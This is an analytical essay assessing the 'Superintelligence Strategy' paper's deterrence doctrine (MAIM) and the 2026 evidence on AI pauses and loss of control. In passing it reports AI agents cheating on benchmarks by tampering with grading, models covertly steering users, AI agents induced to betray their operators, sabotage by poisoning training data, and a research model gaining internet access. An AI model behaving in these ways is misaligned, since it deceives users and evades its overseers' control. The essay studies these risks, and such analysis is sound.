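Hendrycks's estimate of what research can accomplish changed more. In 2021, he and his co-authors hoped that better research would make safety cheap enough for companies to adopt. By his interview with Frazier, he saw little point in pressing companies and urged people to pressure their governments instead. The earlier argument still applies despite his pessimism about companies, because if a company will spend only slightly more on safety, it matters a great deal how much safety that money can buy.

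### Research since the strategy

Hendrycks still does technical work. In September 2026, the Center for AI Safety released CheatBench, which gives AI agents difficult tasks and chances to cheat, such as by finding hidden answers or tampering with the grading. It is a modern version of the boat-racing problem from his 2021 agenda. Another 2026 paper describes training models to stop covertly steering users on political topics, and a third describes an attempt to measure whether things go well or badly for the AIs themselves.

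*AI Deterrence by Betrayal*, a May 2026 paper by Hendrycks and co-authors, combines his interests in alignment and deterrence. It considers what happens if a rival induces a country's AI agents to turn against the people they work for, and argues that the loyalty of AI systems will become an immensely valuable strategic asset. This argument gives defense ministries a self-interested reason to fund alignment, and it would have fit easily into the competitiveness pillar of "Superintelligence Strategy" a year earlier.

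In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) discusses whose values AI should have and calls the influence of utilitarians at AI companies an "insider threat". Utilitarians judge actions by the total wellbeing they produce, and he fears that some would risk human extinction for a universe full of blissful AIs. He wants AIs to follow commonsense morality, and proposes his own theory, Eigenism, which holds that people should care more about those they are more closely connected to.

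The evidence for an insider threat is thin. Hendrycks relies on personal ties between AI staff and the effective altruism movement, and on a Berkeley researcher's estimate that about 10 percent of AI professionals are comfortable with extinction because AI would be morally superior. He concedes that perhaps none of the influential employees he names would endorse extinction. Still, the essay shows that he cares a great deal about what AI systems value. He also says that effective altruists hold the leading alignment positions at OpenAI and DeepMind, which may be another reason he would not want to give existing alignment teams more money.

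Hendrycks suggests that the US government could block utilitarian influence once AI can do most AI research, because companies will then depend less on individual employees. This fits awkwardly with "Superintelligence Strategy", which warns that people could lose control altogether at close to that point. A government that waited until then to decide what AI should value might be too late.

### The author and the document

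These papers are good evidence that Hendrycks does not neglect alignment. He has worked on how to define, measure and improve it, and has continued to do so since publishing the strategy. Critics can dispute his choice of methods or his low opinion of other people's, but those are disagreements within the field about how to work on alignment.

His record isn't evidence about his co-authors, however. The Center for AI Safety lists one later paper each for Schmidt and Wang, both from October 2025 and written with Hendrycks. Neither paper is about alignment. Schmidt's proposes a definition of artificial general intelligence, and Wang's measures how much remote work AI can automate.

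Hendrycks's other work also makes some of the paper's omissions harder to excuse. "Superintelligence Strategy" doesn't explain how a developer would notice that an AI had acquired goals of its own, although Hendrycks had helped publish a preliminary method for doing so three weeks earlier. If the paper had kept to deterrence, he could fairly reply that a paper on national security doesn't have to cover everything its lead author knows, and that technical readers could find the rest elsewhere. But it also makes recommendations on drones, immigration, chip factories and the legal duties of AI agents, and a request for research on controlling AI would have added only a paragraph.

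## Whether deterrence can reduce the risk of losing control

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang can argue that deterrence is itself a way of keeping AI under control. If states stop one another from starting a reckless intelligence recursion, nobody loses control of one, at least while the threat holds. Critics who say that deterrence has replaced alignment in the strategy instead assume that the two compete.

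### The argument in steps

*Superintelligence Strategy* starts its argument with the claim that officials may accept a double-digit risk of losing control when they fear defeat. Even a 10 percent risk is about 33,000 times Compton's limit of three in a million for the first atomic test. The Manhattan Project scientists could calculate their risk, and they went ahead because it seemed to be below that limit.

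People who build AI now commonly put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more. In *We're all going to die?*, the political scientist Gunitsky (2026) lists estimates of 10 percent from the head of alignment science at Anthropic, 20 percent from Elon Musk, and 10 to 25 percent from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Gunitsky warns that these figures express personal confidence, since there are no past cases to count. Still, Musk and Amodei both run companies that develop AI despite these estimates, so a government at odds with a rival could plausibly accept a similar gamble.

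The threat of sabotage is supposed to change that calculation. Under MAIM, a state can expect to lose its project if any capable rival considers it too dangerous. In an unrestrained race, the government most willing to take risks decides how much risk everyone runs, but if MAIM works, that decision passes to the most cautious government with the means to interfere. This is the best reason to regard deterrence as a safety policy, and it doesn't depend on governments trusting one another.

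Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the resulting standoff to postpone superintelligence, but they don't want it to last for decades. While it lasts, states would have a reason to accept inspections, because a rival that can see what a data center is doing is less likely to attack it by mistake.

Finally, once AI has made states richer and improved relations have followed, states would jointly supervise a slow recursion, with a low tolerance for risk and an agreed division of the benefits. The strategy therefore ends with superintelligence rather than a permanent ban. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe this last stage in a single sentence of their conclusion and don't explain who would supervise the recursion.

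### An illustration: two projects and a delay

Take again the two states that each run a recursion with an independent 10 percent risk. The chance that both keep control is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent, which leaves the 19 percent chance of at least one loss. For *n* projects that each carry a risk *p*, the formula is:

$$\Pr(\text{at least one loss}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

The formula contains no term for time. If both states wait five years and then run the same projects with the same safeguards, they face the same 19 percent. Everyone gains five years, which is worth a lot, but the gamble at the end is no better. These invented cases show what would improve it:

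| Case | Risk per project | Projects | Chance of at least one loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both states race now | 10% | 2 | 19% |
| Both wait, and safety doesn't improve | 10% | 2 | 19% |
| Both wait, and safety improves | 2% | 2 | About 4% |
| They wait, then run one joint project | 2% | 1 | 2% |

Deterrence could lower the total risk by reducing the number of projects. But delay lowers it only if somebody uses the time to make each project safer, and a threat of sabotage doesn't make projects safer. To keep the combined risk of two projects within Compton's limit, researchers would have to reduce each project's risk to about 1.5 in a million.

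The 19 percent total assumes that the two projects' risks are independent. If both relied on the same flawed method, they might fail together, and the total would be closer to 10 percent than to 19. In either case, waiting without improving the method wouldn't help.

### Whether the threat would work

Mowshowitz doubts that the major powers will ever share the beliefs MAIM requires. He thinks governments would be tempted to pretend that a rival's project wasn't happening or wasn't important. He also notes that states have rarely launched preventive strikes, even when a strike would have made strategic sense.

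Hendrycks and Khoja respond to this doubt in their September 2025 reply to critics, though they address others who raised it and don't mention Mowshowitz. They argue that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rival technology and that military hackers need little excuse to prepare attacks on it. They write that many American analysts already understand the stakes, and that it would be unwise to assume Chinese analysts don't. They add that norms can change, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

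This answer better supports the claim that a state can attack than the claim that its rival will expect it to. An agency may have an attack ready while the leaders who would have to order it remain unconvinced. Deterrence requires the rival to believe those leaders would give the order, and the rival can learn little about that from routine spying.

Mowshowitz also asks what a few months of sabotage would gain. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. The state would have to spend money on protection instead of research. If rivals tied their threats specifically to a recursion, the state would have a reason to choose a less dangerous method. And if it ignored every warning, other governments would at least know that warnings would not stop it. The effect on the choice of method matters most for control, because a state that switches from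 a recursion to a slower method has reduced the risk even if it is still racing.

The most detailed criticism of MAIM's red line is *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligence. Abecassis argues that by the time a rival has AIs capable of a recursion, other states have almost no time to react. AI research also becomes automated gradually, so a state could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. A company that trains a model to write better software will probably also make it better at AI research, even if no one intends it.

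Monitoring adds a circular problem. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. But a state can't credibly threaten to punish what it can't detect, and it may need those inspections to detect it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have a recursion taking months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. They deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test that threshold. If the start of a recursion proves too late to intervene, they suggest that inspections could help states enforce earlier limits. They expect deterrence to start with what each state can do alone and develop into international verification.

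With their fallback, they concede much to Abecassis, who also wants earlier limits, on the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power. Those limits would be much easier to monitor, but they would prevent advanced AI development altogether. That is close to the moratorium that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reject, but backed by force. Until inspections begin, spies would also have to detect a recursion on their own, which is their hardest task.

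Like Mowshowitz, Abecassis doubts that sabotage can do more than delay a project. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotage each other. These attacks slow both sides but have never halted development, though Abecassis calls the sample limited.

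Hendrycks and Khoja's reply that MAIM needn't prevent superintelligence to be useful works better for loss of control than for strategic monopoly. A state that fears domination has to stop its rival or at least keep up, whereas any delay might help a state that fears an uncontrolled AI, provided that the rival uses the time to work on safety. But a government whose training runs keep failing may be more inclined to skip safety tests than to add them.

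In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that nuclear deterrence is a poor guide to deterrence through AI sabotage. They identify seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective, including an unmistakable red line, attacks that the other side can see coming, and retaliation that is almost certain to succeed. AI sabotage clearly lacks some of these features and may lack the rest. They also warn that an attack on a data center could provoke nuclear retaliation, and this threat might deter the saboteur.

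Nuclear weapons and advanced AI also differ in how reliably their owners can control them. A warhead stays where its owners put it, so two nuclear powers can keep their arsenals for decades without using them. An advanced AI might not stay under its owner's control, so deterrence has to prevent states from building the dangerous system at all.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that they used the nuclear comparison to teach the idea and that their argument doesn't depend on it. MAIM works by preemption, so it needs no retaliatory force and the saboteur can remain anonymous. They hope MAIM will hold for some years, until states can build something more stable. These replies answer several of the seven points, but they do less to explain how a rival would recognize a dangerous project in time, or why a nuclear-armed government would tolerate the attack.

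In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, one of the critics, later estimated a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China did expect this, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that it would resort to sabotage, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these estimates give about a 25 percent chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months. They are one analyst's guesses, but a one-in-four chance of a substantial delay would be worth having if the attempt didn't make war much more likely.

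### What a standoff would do for alignment

Hendrycks and Khoja treat loss of control as a reason for deterrence. They argue that if a country began a recursion, even its allies would have reason for alarm. But they offer no alignment program and don't discuss what safety researchers should accomplish before the standoff ends. They propose escalation ladders, inspections and clearer red lines. These might get the two states in the illustration to wait, but each project would still carry a 10 percent risk.

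In Delaney's analysis, the value of a successful standoff is the probability that people solve alignment in the extra time, multiplied by the value of a future that the United States and China share. Delaney therefore recommends technical alignment research to both supporters and opponents of MAIM, since faster progress would shorten the pause the world needs.

A standoff might even make alignment harder. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) discuss the worry that several years of deterrence would produce more dangerous systems. Each state would want AIs that strongly favored its own side, policed its rivals and could defeat a powerful enemy. Developers would then have a reason to encourage power-seeking, the trait alignment researchers fear most in a system they can't control.

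They answer that states would train AIs to serve state interests anyway, so it is unclear how much worse deterrence would make things. Deterrence would also give researchers more time to develop alignment techniques. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that the net effect on misalignment is uncertain, which seems right. Hendrycks's 2026 paper on betrayal makes a self-interested case for funding alignment, which also counts in favor of deterrence.

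How much alignment research can achieve during a standoff depends partly on whether it needs access to the most capable systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, describe a common argument for it, that researchers learn most from the most capable systems and will increasingly need those systems' help. If that is true, freezing AI development would slow safety work as well. MAIM would then have an advantage over Abecassis's earlier limits on chips or computing power, because a red line at recursion would let researchers study and use powerful systems that fall short of it. The earlier limits would be easier to enforce but would leave researchers with weaker systems.

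Any time gained through deterrence would also be limited. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that sabotage does little to stop improvements in algorithms and hardware, so developers will eventually be able to advance AI without large data centers. Safety research would have to succeed before then.

Some kinds of sabotage could also undermine control directly. The methods in *Superintelligence Strategy* include poisoning a rival's training data and corrupting its model weights. An attack that ruined the model would only cause delay, but one that left it powerful and unreliable could produce the kind of system the saboteur feared. Hendrycks and Khoja don't address this possibility.

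### The evidence from 2026

At least by Amodei's account, AI companies have not yet crossed the paper's main red line. In a November 2026 passage quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Amodei describes a spectrum of ways to use AI to develop AI. At one end, companies have for years used AI to speed up calculations on their chips and write code for filtering data. At the other end, AIs would build their own successors without any human intervention or understanding. Amodei says that AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon, and that any company that tried it would be acting dangerously.

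This supports Hendrycks's view that fully autonomous recursion is worth preventing. It also supports the complaint that the red line is blurry, since the head of a leading laboratory says the industry still needs a principled way to draw it. Amodei proposes a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which companies couldn't use a significantly stronger model to improve future ones. An inspector inside the company could check compliance much more easily than a foreign spy could.

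Two leading companies also paused some of their work voluntarily. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. Amodei said the company wanted better security and alignment first and that no incident had prompted the decision (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026).

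Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that Anthropic's delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic has also said it will try waiting 14 days before using a new model for AI research. The group predicts that if Anthropic kept this up as AI progress accelerated, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay it by about two months.

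Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang dismissed voluntary halts because they are hard to verify and because armed forces want the capabilities that a moratorium would forbid. They also wrote that voluntary pauses by industry could not change the race. In 2026, companies did sometimes pause to their own disadvantage, which readers of the paper might not have expected. But the pauses were short and partial, and they aren't evidence of whether rival states would halt together.

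Amodei's reasoning is also much like the paper's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so a company or country that wants to keep its lead can't pause longer than that.

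Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows, and so would probably require international coordination. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also hold that pauses by one side aren't enough, but Lifland would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it was serious, then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. Sabotage is one way to enforce such a deal, but the fact that company pauses are weak doesn't show that threats have to come before negotiations.

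Unlike MAIM, Anthropic's delay comes with a plan for using the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei had already argued for slower progress so that risk prevention could keep up. A LessWrong commenter noted that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety. It is unclear whether this will lower the risk much. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

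The best-known American government measures of 2026 don't resemble MAIM. In September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on superintelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The accord leaves the companies to restrain themselves, whereas MAIM relies on their country's rivals to restrain them.

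Some government may have secret plans to sabotage a rival's AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja think such preparations are part of an intelligence agency's job. But secret plans would not amount to the policy *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends, which requires each side to know the other is ready to act.

The strategy's final step depends on cooperation with China, which has made only a little progress. Amodei welcomes White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could reduce the misunderstandings that make a standoff dangerous. But Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). The two countries are still far from supervising a recursion together.
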